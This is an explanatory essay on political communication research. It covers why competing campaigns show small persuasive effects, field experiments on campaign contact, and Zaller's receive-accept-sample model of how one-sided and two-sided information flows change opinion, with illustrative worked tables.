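# One-sided information flows and opinion change without competing messages

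## Small campaign effects and the question they raise

The best-known finding about election campaigns in political communication research is that they change few votes. But when politicians, officials and journalists nearly all back one position, polls have sometimes recorded swings in opinion of tens of percentage points. This difference may arise because opposing election campaigns undo most of each other's work, while a united leadership has nobody working against it.

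The small effects are odd given how much campaigns spend. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) reports that campaigns for federal office and for governor spent over $5 billion on TV and radio ads in the 2024 US cycle, and another $1.3 billion on ads on Meta's and Google's platforms, excluding spending by third-party groups. In *The Great Divide*, Mutz (2012) disputes the inference that ads must work because campaigns spend so much on them. Consultants learn mostly from wins and losses, and they tend to credit everything a winning campaign did, so a useless practice can survive for a long time.

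An information flow is the stream of political messages on a subject that reaches a public over a period. The flow is one-sided when nearly all the messages push opinion in the same direction. It is two-sided when opposing messages both reach the public, even if one side's are stronger, as in a US presidential race where one candidate outspends the other two to one. A one-sided flow can occur when a government controls the press, or in a democracy when the parties happen to agree.

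A one-sided message, unlike a one-sided flow, is a single speech, ad or article that leaves out the arguments against its own case. Research on such messages goes back to the Second World War, when the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, working for the US Army, played soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war against Japan would be long. Some soldiers heard only the supporting arguments, and others heard a version that also mentioned opposing arguments. The experiment concerned how to write a message, whereas whether a flow is one-sided depends on what else people hear. Most campaign ads are one-sided messages in a two-sided flow. If every party leader gave a balanced speech and reached the same conclusion, the flow would be one-sided even though the individual speeches were not.

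### The Columbia studies and monopolization

Between the world wars, American scholars worried a good deal about propaganda. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis sent schools materials to teach people to recognize it. As Mutz points out, hardly any scholar of the period claimed to have evidence of massive effects; they assumed that the media could have great influence and wanted to protect the public from it.

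Measurement of campaign effects began in the 1940s, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University interviewed the same people repeatedly during a campaign. In their first study, in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential race, only 8 percent changed their minds between May and the November election. Those few paid very little attention to political media, which made it hard to argue that campaign messages had persuaded them. These results led to the idea of "minimal effects", the view that campaigns and media change few votes or opinions. The pattern has lasted. In 2008, by Mutz's account, 70 to 80 percent of partisans knew how they would vote well before the general election campaign officially began.

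The Erie County figure describes voters during two competing campaigns. A voter would stay put if both parties pulled equally hard or if neither could move them, so the figure can't distinguish between these explanations. The voters who changed their minds had low exposure to the campaigns, but this is weak evidence about whether campaigns persuade, because the people who follow politics most closely are also the most committed partisans.

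Lazarsfeld himself thought the result had limits. In their 1948 essay *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*, he and Robert Merton, another Columbia sociologist, named three conditions that make propaganda effective. One was "monopolization", meaning that the media carry little or no counterpropaganda. The others were "canalization", which is steering attitudes people already hold, and support from face-to-face contact. They saw monopolization under authoritarian governments, and something near it in American wartime propaganda. Where opposing propaganda was in balance, they expected the net effect to be negligible. So the same research group claimed, in the same decade, both that campaigns do little and that unopposed propaganda can do a lot. But Lazarsfeld and Merton argued from cases and had no measurements comparing the same message with and without opposition.

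The political scientist John Zaller, whose receive-accept-sample model describes how people take in messages and form opinions from them, later made the point more strongly. According to Mutz's summary, he holds that each side's campaign has a huge persuasive effect but the two effects cancel out, so if one candidate stopped advertising, the other would win in a landslide.

### Field experiments on campaign contact

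Much better evidence on campaigns came later, from randomized field experiments. In these experiments, a real campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare their candidate choices with those of voters who weren't contacted. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing experiments with nine new studies. They covered mail, phone calls, canvassing, television and online ads, with little evidence on the last two.

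Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies with a national canvassing organization. Voters first filled in a long online survey on many subjects, which made them less likely to connect it with the later visit. A canvasser then came to the door and delivered either the case for a candidate or a placebo message. Further surveys measured which candidate the voters preferred.

In general elections, campaign contact within two months of election day had an average effect of about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the existing literature was that a contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought defensible was one in 175. After adding their own studies, they estimated the effect of personal contact at 0.58 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The organization that canvassed in those studies raised support for its candidate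 by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so poor canvassing doesn't explain the small effects in general elections.

Campaign contact worked in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't use a party label to tell which side is theirs. It also worked in general elections when campaigns made contact early and researchers measured the effect immediately, but those gains did not last. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing that began in late August raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. When the organization repeated the same canvassing program in the final weeks, it had no effect. Television ads for Governor Rick Perry of Texas and mailers in state legislative races also had early effects that faded.

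A few late efforts seemed to succeed. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, then wrote to them about their Republican senator's record, which many of them had misunderstood. The mailing changed how some of them voted. Kalla and Broockman think such opportunities are rare and expensive to find, and they warn that the few positive results may be due to chance.

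Their explanation combines party loyalty with competing information. Near a general election, voters have already heard nearly everything they care to retain from the news and elsewhere, and most can follow their party. Months earlier, a canvasser may still tell them something new. Forgetting could explain why the early gains disappeared (Perry's vanished within a week), but not why the same messages failed to produce even a brief effect in the autumn. By then, voters were hearing far more from both sides, though more of them had also made up their minds.

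One comparison in the meta-analysis is evidence against attributing small campaign effects entirely to opposing messages. Nearly all the primaries and ballot measures were competitive, yet contact still persuaded voters. Kalla and Broockman conclude that competition alone does not eliminate persuasion and that party labels must explain part of the small effects. This is a real problem for the view that opposing campaigns cancel each other out, but it does not refute it, because they counted a race as competitive when a reasonable observer would have thought the result uncertain, and one side can send most of the messages even in a close race.

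### Later archives of campaign experiments

Researchers have since tested many more ads. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reported 59 experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign, in which respondents watched either campaign ads or a placebo. Where the researchers asked, more than 90 percent of the people who had watched a campaign ad said afterwards that they had. Yet the average effect on vote choice was only 0.7 of a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, according to the corrected table in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. The effect on candidates' favorability was detectable but tiny, at 0.056 of a scale point.

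Campaigns now run tests like these themselves. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed the complete archive of the testing company Swayable, so campaigns could not hold back disappointing results. The archive holds 146 experiments on 617 ads by 51 campaigns, with over 500,000 respondents. In the 2018 races, the average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points immediately after viewing. In 2020, the figure was 1.2 points for races below the presidency and 0.8 for the presidential race.

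People who take a survey answer right after watching the ad, so effects in ordinary life are expected to be smaller. Hewitt and colleagues divided survey effects by about 100 to estimate field effects. In the figures that *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* restates, a survey effect of 1.51 points for the 2020 down-ballot ads becomes 0.015 of a point in the field. Even so, the researchers calculate that choosing a better ad could decide a close race if the campaign shows it to millions of people.

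All these experiments added a message to what voters were already seeing. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) instead removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Their randomized study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They detected no effect on candidate favorability, turnout, political knowledge or polarization.

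Removing the ads may not have removed much persuasion, because users saw mostly their own party's ads, and nearly half of the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations. The estimated effect on votes is also imprecise. Allcott and colleagues calculate that full exposure to Facebook ads gained a user's own party about two net votes per hundred people, with an interval from just below zero to about four. (A voter who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.) A true effect near the top of that range would matter in a close state.

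Longer exposure to one point of view can have larger effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment in which participants saw roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. Their partisan preferences shifted more than people's preferences do in response to most well-studied campaign methods. Participants could still hear the other side elsewhere, so the information flow was not one-sided, but the result does suggest that tests of a single leaflet or ad understate the effect of sustained exposure.

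### Net, marginal and unopposed effects

"The effect of campaigns" can refer to at least three quantities. The net effect is the change in opinion that remains after both sides have campaigned. The marginal effect is the change that a little more campaigning produces beyond the existing level. The unopposed effect is the change that one side's whole campaign would produce if the other side were silent.

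Suppose that half of all voters would support candidate A if nobody campaigned, and that each candidate who campaigns sends out a hundred mailings. The table gives A's support, in percent, in two imaginary electorates.

| | Easily persuaded electorate | Hardly persuadable electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither candidate campaigns | 50 | 50 |
| Only A campaigns | 62 | 51.5 |
| Only B campaigns | 39 | 49.5 |
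| Both campaign | 51 | 51 |
| Both campaign, and A sends one more mailing | 51.01 | 51.01 |

In both electorates the net effect is one point in A's favor, and the marginal effect of A's extra mailing is a hundredth of a point, too small for any experiment of realistic size to detect. The unopposed effect of A's campaign is 12 points in the easily persuaded electorate and 1.5 in the hard-to-persuade one. An extra mailing does little in the first electorate because voters there have already received a hundred from A, and little in the second because even the earlier mailings had little effect.

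Kalla and Broockman say that the experiments they reviewed mostly measured the marginal effect of one contact. They also argue that randomization rules out the old explanation that campaigns look weak only because they cancel each other out. The opposing campaign did not know which voters were in the treatment group, so it could not have aimed extra replies at them. An estimated effect of zero therefore cannot be a gain from the contact offset by a loss from such replies. This argument is right about the contact itself, but voters in both groups had been exposed to the same months of argument from both parties before the canvasser arrived, and the experiments did not vary that exposure.

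Kalla and Broockman also have a reply to part of this. Hardly any of the voters in their canvassing studies had received another persuasive visit at the door, so theirs was typically the first. But a first visit can still repeat a familiar argument, and according to their own theory, voters near election day have already heard the arguments. Allcott and colleagues came closer to testing a whole campaign, but they studied only one platform at a time and removed both parties' ads together, while television and the news continued.

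None of these studies measured an unopposed effect in a general election, which leaves open whether a small effect shows that persuasion is weak or that an opponent has matched it. Stopping A's entire campaign while B's continued would distinguish the two imaginary electorates, because A would fall to 39 percent in one and only to 49.5 percent in the other. Kalla and Broockman propose a step in that direction. A party committee could randomly choose which legislative districts to target, and researchers could then measure the effect of the whole effort.

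## How people take in a single stream of messages

Without a direct measurement of how unopposed messages change opinion, any estimate of the effect depends on a theory of how messages affect people. The usual starting point is the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model from Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). It describes the process from when a message reaches someone to when that person answers a pollster, and it predicts whose opinions change most when nearly all messages favor one side.

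Most of the ideas in Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) were already a decade or more old when it was published. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, called the book mainly an organizational achievement. He took from the political scientist Philip Converse (1962) and the psychologist William McGuire (1968) the idea that a person must first take in a message and then accept it to be persuaded, and that what helps with the first step often hinders the second. Someone who follows the news closely meets more arguments than a neighbor who ignores it, but also knows more that can be used to resist them. People who follow the news moderately may therefore be the easiest to persuade. Zaller added values and party loyalty as sources of resistance, and combined these ideas with a theory of how people answer survey questions.

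### The four axioms

The model rests on four axioms, which the one-page summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* reproduces. According to the reception axiom, the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to come across and understand messages about it. Researchers usually treat political awareness, meaning how much a person follows and understands politics, as a proxy for engagement. They measure awareness mostly with factual questions.

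Under the resistance axiom, people tend to resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Predispositions are the stable values, interests and party loyalties that make a person readier to accept some messages than others. Suppose a voter who dislikes military spending hears that the army's missiles are old and unreliable. She'll probably dismiss the argument if she knows it comes from the hawks she has always voted against. Otherwise, she may accept it as a plain fact about missiles. Zaller calls the information that connects an argument to a person's predispositions a cueing message. It is separate from the argument and is often news about who supports or opposes a policy.

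Once the voter accepts the argument, it becomes a consideration, which *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) defines as a reason for favoring one side of an issue over the other. Zaller and Feldman think most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. The voter may believe both that the missiles are unreliable and that the Pentagon wastes money.

The last two axioms describe how a person answers a pollster. Under the accessibility axiom, the more recently she has thought about a consideration, the faster it comes to mind. Under the response axiom, she answers by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Zaller's later essay gives the example of a man who wants public services but hates paying for them. He may tell a pollster around the April tax deadline that he favors cutting services, then say the opposite a few months later,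 after a news report about teacher layoffs.

People often answer the same survey question differently at different times. Zaller and Feldman report that when interviewers put the same questions to the same Americans in January and June 1980, only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer twice, and chance alone would have produced about 30 percent. Question order also affects answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 percent of those who had first considered whether Russia should admit American reporters.

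Other scholars attribute the instability to measurement error, arguing that people have firm attitudes but survey questions capture them badly. Both explanations are probably partly right. If vague questions alone caused the instability, well-informed people should be about as inconsistent as everyone else. Researchers have mostly found them more consistent, but still far from perfectly so.

Zaller's formula for the answer, as recorded in Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, is

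P(liberal answer) = L / (L + C)

where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available in the person's mind. In effect, one consideration drawn at random decides the answer. If our voter holds six considerations against a bigger defense budget and two in favor, she gives the liberal answer 75 percent of the time. If she accepts four more in favor, the figure drops to 50 percent. She hasn't given up any belief or gone through a conversion. In his chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992), Zaller keeps the word "attitude" only for convenience, and means by attitude change a lasting shift in the balance of considerations.

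The size of the existing stock matters as well. A political enthusiast with 60 considerations against and 20 in favor also starts at 75 percent, but the same four additions move him only to 71 percent. Zaller calls this inertial resistance. It is a reason to expect a leaflet in the last week of a long campaign to have little effect, even if nobody answers it.

### The arithmetic of one message

To work out who will change, Zaller multiplies the chances of the two steps:

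P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept | received)

The second term is the chance that a person accepts the message, given that it got through. The "message" here is best thought of as a whole stream of similar communications over some period, such as months of speeches and news reports calling for a larger defense budget. The book makes both chances depend on personal traits through logistic curves, which are S-shaped and stay between 0 and 1. Writing A for awareness and V for a predisposition in favor of the message, a simplified version is

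P(receive) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a₀ + a₁A)])

P(accept | received) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁A + b₂V)])

A louder message raises a₀. The coefficient a₁ is positive because aware people receive more messages, and b₂ is positive because people are more likely to accept messages that fit their values. Among people whose values conflict with the message, b₁ is negative as long as cues are available to alert them to the conflict. The first formula omits V because Zaller assumes that people don't avoid messages just because they would dislike them.

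The table works this through for people disposed against a message. The numbers are illustrative and come from no survey.

| | Low awareness | Middle awareness | High awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving the message | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chance of accepting it, with cues | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of change, with cues | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Chance of change, without cues (acceptance stays at 0.80) | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
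| Chance of change, with cues and a much louder message | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

When cues are present, moderately aware people change their opinions most, because the least aware would accept the message but rarely hear it, and the most aware hear it but reject it. Without cues, awareness no longer helps people resist the message and only makes them more likely to receive it, so the most aware become the easiest to persuade, at 0.72.

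The last row keeps the cues but makes the message more intense, multiplying everyone's odds of receiving it by 16. Reception rises to 0.80, 0.96 and 0.99. The least aware now move most, because many more of them receive the message and they have little to resist it with. The most aware move only from 0.18 to 0.20, because most of them were already receiving it. In this version of the model, no amount of repetition takes them past 0.20.

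If the three groups are equal in size, average change is 21 percent in the ordinary case, 45 percent without cues and 44 percent with the louder message. So removing cues and making the message louder can produce similar total change, but in nearly opposite sets of people.

### The mainstream pattern

Elite consensus means agreement among the politicians, officials, experts and journalists whom the public hears on an issue. When they agree, both liberals and conservatives hear that people on their own side support the policy, and neither group gets a cue to resist it. Support should then rise steadily with political awareness in both groups. Zaller calls this the mainstream pattern, and his best-known case is American opinion early in the Vietnam War.

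When leaders split along party lines, the prediction changes. People disposed in favor of a message accept it readily whatever they know about politics, so their chances of change look like the no-cue row of the table: 0.16, 0.48 and 0.72. Their opponents follow the row with cues: 0.16, 0.30 and 0.18. The gap between the two camps is zero among the least aware and 54 points among the most aware. Polarization of this kind, widest among the people who know most, would show that awareness alone doesn't make people agree with the establishment. (A separate two-message model, which Zaller (1991) introduced in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, deals with opposing streams that reach the same people.)

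In this model, the best-informed citizens are the most easily swayed under consensus, although people tend to think of propaganda as working on the ignorant. The model treats political knowledge as largely knowledge of who stands where, which helps people recognize the other side's arguments but doesn't protect them when they hear only one side.

A one-sided flow can still include cues, though, and their presence matters for the unopposed effect. If candidate B stopped campaigning, voters would still know which party candidate A belonged to. B's supporters would hear only A's arguments, but the better informed among them would still reject many of those. A's unopposed campaign would therefore resemble the rows with cues in the table. When party leaders all endorse the same policy, they remove the reason for resisting it, which a rival's silence can't do. This fits Kalla and Broockman's view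 that party labels explain part of the small effects in general elections.

Support that rises with awareness doesn't prove the mechanism, however. Aware people also tend to be better educated and better off, and they may agree with leaders because they share their interests, or because the leaders are right. A single survey can't separate these possibilities, so researchers need to observe whether opinion changes when the flow of messages changes, or compare issues on which leaders agree with issues on which they don't.

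### Testing the one-message model

In his chapter *Tests of the one-message model* (1992), Zaller tests the theory on support for foreign wars, presidential approval and racial attitudes. He first checks whether the pattern of change depends on how intense the messages are and how familiar the issue is, as the theory predicts. Intense messages reach even inattentive people, and on a familiar issue even they can tell which side suits them, so awareness should matter less in both cases. He then examines resistance at the level of individual considerations, and finally uses the model to explain why generations differ in their openness to new ideas.

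Presidential approval is a good test because a run of bad news pushes it in one direction while everyone knows the president's party. Moderately aware people should therefore change their opinions the most, producing the hump in the table's row with cues. Wikisum's notes on the book list presidential popularity among the cases where this group proved the most susceptible. The notes also match the table's other two patterns, with the least aware most susceptible when the flow is very intense, as in presidential elections, and the most aware most susceptible when people have little partisan basis for resistance, as early in a primary.

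The flow of messages changed unusually suddenly in November 1986, when the Iran-Contra scandal broke. Americans learned that officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted the money to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The news was heavily one-sided against the president, and Zaller used the episode as an example of such a flow. Some Republican senators did defend Reagan, so the fall in his approval was the net effect of both messages and may have been somewhat smaller than it would have been without their defense.

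That year's National Election Study, a large academic survey, included interviews from before and after the disclosure. Afterward, people's views on intervention in Central America had more influence on how they judged Reagan, especially among those who knew little about politics. Approval can fall without anyone accepting a new argument, because the news makes considerations people already hold easier to recall. The RAS model accounts for this with its accessibility axiom. But the one-message formula contains only reception and acceptance, so an analyst who fits it to approval ratings will count such a fall as persuasion, even if approval would recover once the news turned to other topics.

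Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the two steps separately using the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The Conservatives supported the agreement and the two opposition parties opposed it. Voters heard messages from both sides, but the reception and resistance axioms should still apply to each side's messages. The survey reached 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the 47 days of the campaign. Dobrzynska and Blais counted a voter as having received the messages if the voter knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States.

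The results supported the reception axiom, with 65 percent of the most aware third of voters knowing the parties' positions, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. Predispositions made no difference to who knew. There was little support for the resistance axiom. Among voters who had received the messages, predispositions were no more closely linked to opinions on free trade for the highly aware than for anyone else. Among voters disposed against the agreement, the least and most aware both swung heavily against it during the campaign, by similar amounts.

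This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Dobrzynska and Blais kept only voters who knew where each party stood, so everyone they studied already had the cue. If cues are what make resistance possible, general awareness should add little once a person has them. Dobrzynska and Blais offer a similar explanation, that voters who receive party messages in a hard-fought campaign can connect them to their values. Their measure of predisposition also drew partly on voters' views about closer ties with the United States, which is close to asking about free trade itself.

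Another of their results challenges the mainstream pattern more strongly. Highly aware Canadians leaned toward free trade in 1988, when party leaders were divided, and toward the Charlottetown Accord, a package of constitutional changes, in 1992, when leaders largely agreed. If aware people side with a proposal whether or not leaders agree on it, then support that rises with awareness can't by itself be evidence that consensus persuaded them.

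Paul Goren, another political scientist, reached a similar conclusion from thirteen cases. After correcting statistically for measurement error, he found that the opinions of poorly informed Americans followed from their general values about as closely as those of the well informed. Zaller objects that the correction removes all the randomness in people's answers, including randomness caused by real ambivalence. Zaller's theory attributes poorly informed people's inconsistency largely to ambivalence, so the correction assumes away what he is trying to explain. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it leaves open how much of the randomness comes from ambivalence and how much from bad questions.

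Zaller also sees a bias in studies of how leaders' messages affect opinion, including his own. Politicians choose their positions partly by guessing what the public will accept, and they keep quiet about causes they expect to lose. Researchers observe only the messages that leaders chose to send, and these probably have a larger average effect than positions picked at random would. The evidence therefore doesn't show that united leaders can persuade the public of anything.

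### Do people absorb messages or reason about them?

The model's citizens are rather passive. They notice whose side an argument is on and accept or reject it accordingly, and neither formula measures the argument's quality. The political scientist Cindy Kam, reviewing the book two decades later, objected that people can actively process what they hear. Psychologists such as Richard Petty and John Cacioppo have shown in experiments that people who care about a subject mentally argue against messages that conflict with their interests or earlier views. If so, people might resist a one-sided stream of messages even without hearing competing ones.

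Zaller replied in 2012 that citizens can think for themselves but seldom do so about politics, at least not on a scale that would change a model of mass opinion. His evidence is that opinions on unrelated subjects line up neatly. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, 84 percent of those who favored higher taxes on the rich wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27 percent of those who did not favor them. Taxes and abortion have no obvious logical connection, so these voters more likely got the combination from their party than reasoned their way to it separately.

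He also compares attitudes to the federal budget deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important in 2007, under George W. Bush, but less likely to in 2011, under Barack Obama. In both years, the gap was widest among well-informed people. This reversal is hard to explain by independent reasoning. Thoughtful partisans might mind a deficit less when they approve of what the money is spent on, but that seems unlikely to explain why the two parties switched positions so neatly.

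Zaller concedes that these figures contain no evidence of the effects of political communication and add only modestly to the case for his model. They show that party loyalty organizes opinion, but the surveys can't show whether people get the party line from politicians on television or from friends and churches.

The sharpest exchange was about the Iraq War. Leonie Huddy, George Marcus and Stanley Feldman, who had written the 1992 paper on survey answers with Zaller, argued that most opinion leaders supported the invasion. Support should therefore have risen with awareness in both parties. It did not, because well-informed Democrats and some well-informed Republicans resisted. The three suggested that critical reporting on the government's case for war had reached and persuaded these people without any party leader telling them what to think.

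Zaller answers that leaders were never united. In October 2002, 61 percent of House Democrats and 42 percent of Senate Democrats voted against authorizing force, so informed Democrats had plenty of cues. Republicans are harder for him to explain, because nearly all their leaders backed the war. He shows that the model fits them if it also includes age, gender and attitudes to immigration, and suggests that some Republicans are simply isolationists. He finds it plausible that news changed some minds but doubts that it mattered much, because most Republicans kept supporting the war in 2003 and 2004 after its official justification had turned out to be false.

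His answer is convincing on the Democrats but less so on the Republicans. An analyst who can keep adding predispositions can make the model fit almost any pattern. Zaller admits that with data from a single survey the model can match many patterns, and he writes that in such cases it "isn't doing any real explanation". The model is more convincing where researchers can follow opinion over time or compare people who heard different messages. Dobrzynska and Blais raise a related worry about intensity and familiarity, which an analyst can judge after seeing the results. To test the mainstream pattern properly, researchers would have to measure how united leaders were before looking at what the public thought.

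On some issues, people don't adopt the position they hear. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, whose work Zaller cites, followed the same Americans from 1982 to 1997 and found their views on abortion almost as stable as their party loyalty. Only nine of 935 had no opinion on abortion in 1982. As the parties took opposite sides, women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, tended to change their party rather than their view. For people like these, an opinion on abortion is itself a predisposition, and the chance that they will accept a message against it is close to zero, even when they hear few or no competing messages.

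People who adopt their leaders' position may still not act on it. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that partisans follow presidents and candidates on major issues but then give those opinions little weight when they vote. Zaller considers this the most awkward finding for his book, though he notes that it rests on a few cases over short periods. If it holds more widely, a one-sided flow could shift opinion on a policy by tens of points in the polls but change far fewer votes. Opinion swings under consensus would then be larger than campaign effects partly because the swings are in opinions about policies, while campaign effects are measured in choices between candidates, which are harder to shift in any case.

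## How opposing messages offset each other

Zaller's one-message model describes most politics poorly because it leaves out opposing messages. In *Two-sided information flows*, Zaller (1992) therefore adds a second message. The dominant message moves much of the public one way, and a less intense "countervalent" message offsets part of that effect. People receive and accept each message separately, so the same person may take in both, one or neither.

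Zaller had applied the idea a year earlier to surveys about the Vietnam War. He used changes over time in the relative strength of pro-war and antiwar messages, along with differences in people's attention and values, to explain both who held which view in a single survey and how opinion moved between surveys.

### A still average and a divided public

Two equal streams of opposing messages can change many people's opinions without moving the average. Suppose hawks are disposed to support a bigger defense budget and doves to oppose it, with equal numbers of each at every level of awareness. Everyone starts with two considerations on each side, so support stands at 50 percent. Each side then sends out ten messages.

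As in the earlier example, people of low, middle and high awareness have a 20, 60 and 90 percent chance, respectively, of receiving any one message. All three groups accept 80 percent of the friendly messages they receive, but they accept 80, 50 and 20 percent of the hostile ones.

A highly aware hawk picks up an average of 7.2 new reasons for the bigger budget (10 × 0.90 × 0.80) and 1.8 against it (10 × 0.90 × 0.20). She already had two on each side, so she now has 9.2 for and 3.8 against, which gives a 71 percent chance that she favors the increase. The table shows the result for each group, in percent. In the middle two rows, people's odds of receiving a dovish message are a sixth as high as before. In the last two, the doves' side sends no messages.

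| | Low awareness | Middle awareness | High awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal streams: hawks | 50 | 58 | 71 |
| Equal streams: doves | 50 | 42 | 29 |
| Weaker dovish stream: hawks | 61 | 69 | 74 |
| Weaker dovish stream: doves | 61 | 58 | 36 |
| No dovish stream: hawks | 64 | 77 | 82 |
| No dovish stream: doves | 64 | 71 | 66 |

With equal opposing streams, average support stays at exactly 50 percent, but a 42-point gap opens between the best-informed hawks and doves, which is the polarization pattern. A pollster who reported only the total would conclude that the debate had no effect. Researchers can see the effect only by breaking the results down by predisposition and awareness.

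Average support for the budget rises to 71 percent without any dovish messages, but only to 60 percent with the weaker dovish stream. Even weak opposition therefore cancels about half of the dominant side's gain. The difference comes mainly from well-informed doves, whose support is 36 percent with the weaker stream and 66 percent without it. Poorly informed doves hardly notice the stream, and their support is 61 percent with it and 64 percent without it.

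These effects are large because people started with few considerations in mind. If everyone began with twenty considerations on each side instead of two, the unopposed hawkish stream would raise average support only to about 54 percent. The two-message model therefore predicts that unopposed campaigns will have large effects on new issues and much smaller ones on subjects people have heard about for years, such as the merits of the two main parties.

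### Tests of the polarization pattern

The 1988 Canadian election should have produced this pattern, because the parties were divided over free trade and news coverage of the agreement was about evenly balanced over the campaign. Reception broadly fitted the model, but the gap in knowledge between the most and least aware did not widen during the campaign. Dobrzynska and Blais had expected it to, because free trade was a new and technical issue.

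The results for acceptance fitted the predictions less well. Among the 1,606 voters in this part of the analysis, the estimated interaction between awareness and predisposition had the opposite sign to the one predicted, though it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the researchers' model, opposition among voters disposed against the agreement rose from 28 percent on the first day of the campaign to 87 percent on the last for the least aware, and from 32 to 75 percent for the most aware.

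One camp came into line with its predispositions during a balanced debate, but its well-informed members did not shift the most. The share of its most aware members with no opinion also rose, from 12 to 24 percent. Dobrzynska and Blais interpret this as ambivalence, because these voters had received the parties' messages. That fits Zaller's view that people hold reasons on both sides, but not his claim that the well informed are best at resisting the other side's arguments.

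The overlap between their measure of predispositions and the free trade question probably doesn't explain the failure, because they report similar results using party loyalty alone.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) concludes from many randomized experiments that people's opinions move in the direction of the information they are given, and by about the same amount whatever their party, age or education. In one experiment, he and two colleagues asked people to read an op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. They ran the experiment with about 1,000 Americans recruited online, and again with policy professionals, including congressional staffers, journalists and lawyers.

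Democrats who hadn't read the op-ed liked the flat tax less than Republicans did, by more than a point on a seven-point scale in the online sample and by nearly 2.5 points among the professionals. In both samples, reading the op-ed moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the flat tax by between half a point and one point.

The results for the professionals are hard to explain with Zaller's theory. Most of the Democrats among them presumably knew who Rand Paul was and had plenty of counterarguments, but the op-ed still changed their opinions. In Zaller's defense, the experiment showed the op-ed to people who might never have opened it otherwise, and reading one op-ed is very different from following a campaign in which their own party repeatedly tells them to reject the idea.

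Coppock also lists the receive-accept-sample model among theories that predict backlash, in which people move away from a message they dislike. This seems inaccurate for the one-message formula, where a hostile message at worst has no effect. In the two-message version, a message could backfire if it provoked a reply from a person's own side, but the reply would be the direct cause of the opinion change.

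If Coppock is right, opposing messages offset each other even more closely than in the table, because both move the same people by similar amounts. Partisans could still move further apart if each camp heard more from its own side. An unopposed campaign would also move the other side's supporters, including the well-informed ones whom Zaller expects to resist, so its total effect could be larger than his model implies.

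### What an advantage in volume is worth

The formula for survey answers, L / (L + C), shows how opposing messages offset each other within one person. Someone with two considerations for a policy and two against gives the favorable answer half the time. If she accepts four more in favor, she has six for and two against, and gives it 75 percent of the time. If she then accepts four more against, she has six on each side and is back to 50 percent.

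Because of inertial resistance, though, another four favorable considerations would now bring her only to 62.5 percent (10 out of 16), whereas the first four brought her to 75 percent. Two evenly matched campaigns can therefore make people's opinions more stable without changing their answers.

Suppose that over a long campaign each side gives her 48 considerations on top of the two she already held for that side. She now holds 50 on each side, so the campaign's net effect is zero. One more favorable consideration would raise her chance of a favorable answer by about half a percentage point, which is the marginal effect. If only one side had campaigned, she would hold 50 considerations against two and give that side's answer 96 percent of the time, an unopposed effect of 46 percentage points. That figure is unrealistically high because the example ignores resistance, inattention and forgetting.

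The same formula implies diminishing returns as one side's advantage in volume grows. If one side supplies r considerations for each one from its rival, and people start with too few considerations to matter, the share of answers that favor the dominant side is r / (r + 1). A ratio of 2 to 1 gives 67 percent, 4 to 1 gives 80 percent and 10 to 1 gives 91 percent. A side that goes from parity to twice its rival's volume therefore gains 17 points, while one that goes from four times to ten times gains only 11.

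At 10 to 1, the dominant side would raise its share by only four points, to 95 percent, if it doubled its output. If the weaker side doubled its much smaller output, the dominant side's share would fall by eight points, to 83 percent. A dominant side may therefore gain more by silencing the remaining opposition than by sending more messages.

Sending ten times as many messages as the other side rarely produces ten times as many accepted considerations, which are what the formula counts. Once nearly everyone has received the dominant side's message, repeating it adds little, whereas a weaker side that has reached few people can still gain many more.

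### Experiments with competing frames

Researchers have tested the effects of competing messages mainly in framing experiments. A frame presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. For example, a hate group's rally can be framed as a matter of free speech or public safety. For years, most of these experiments showed each participant only one frame. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that people in a democracy usually hear rival frames.

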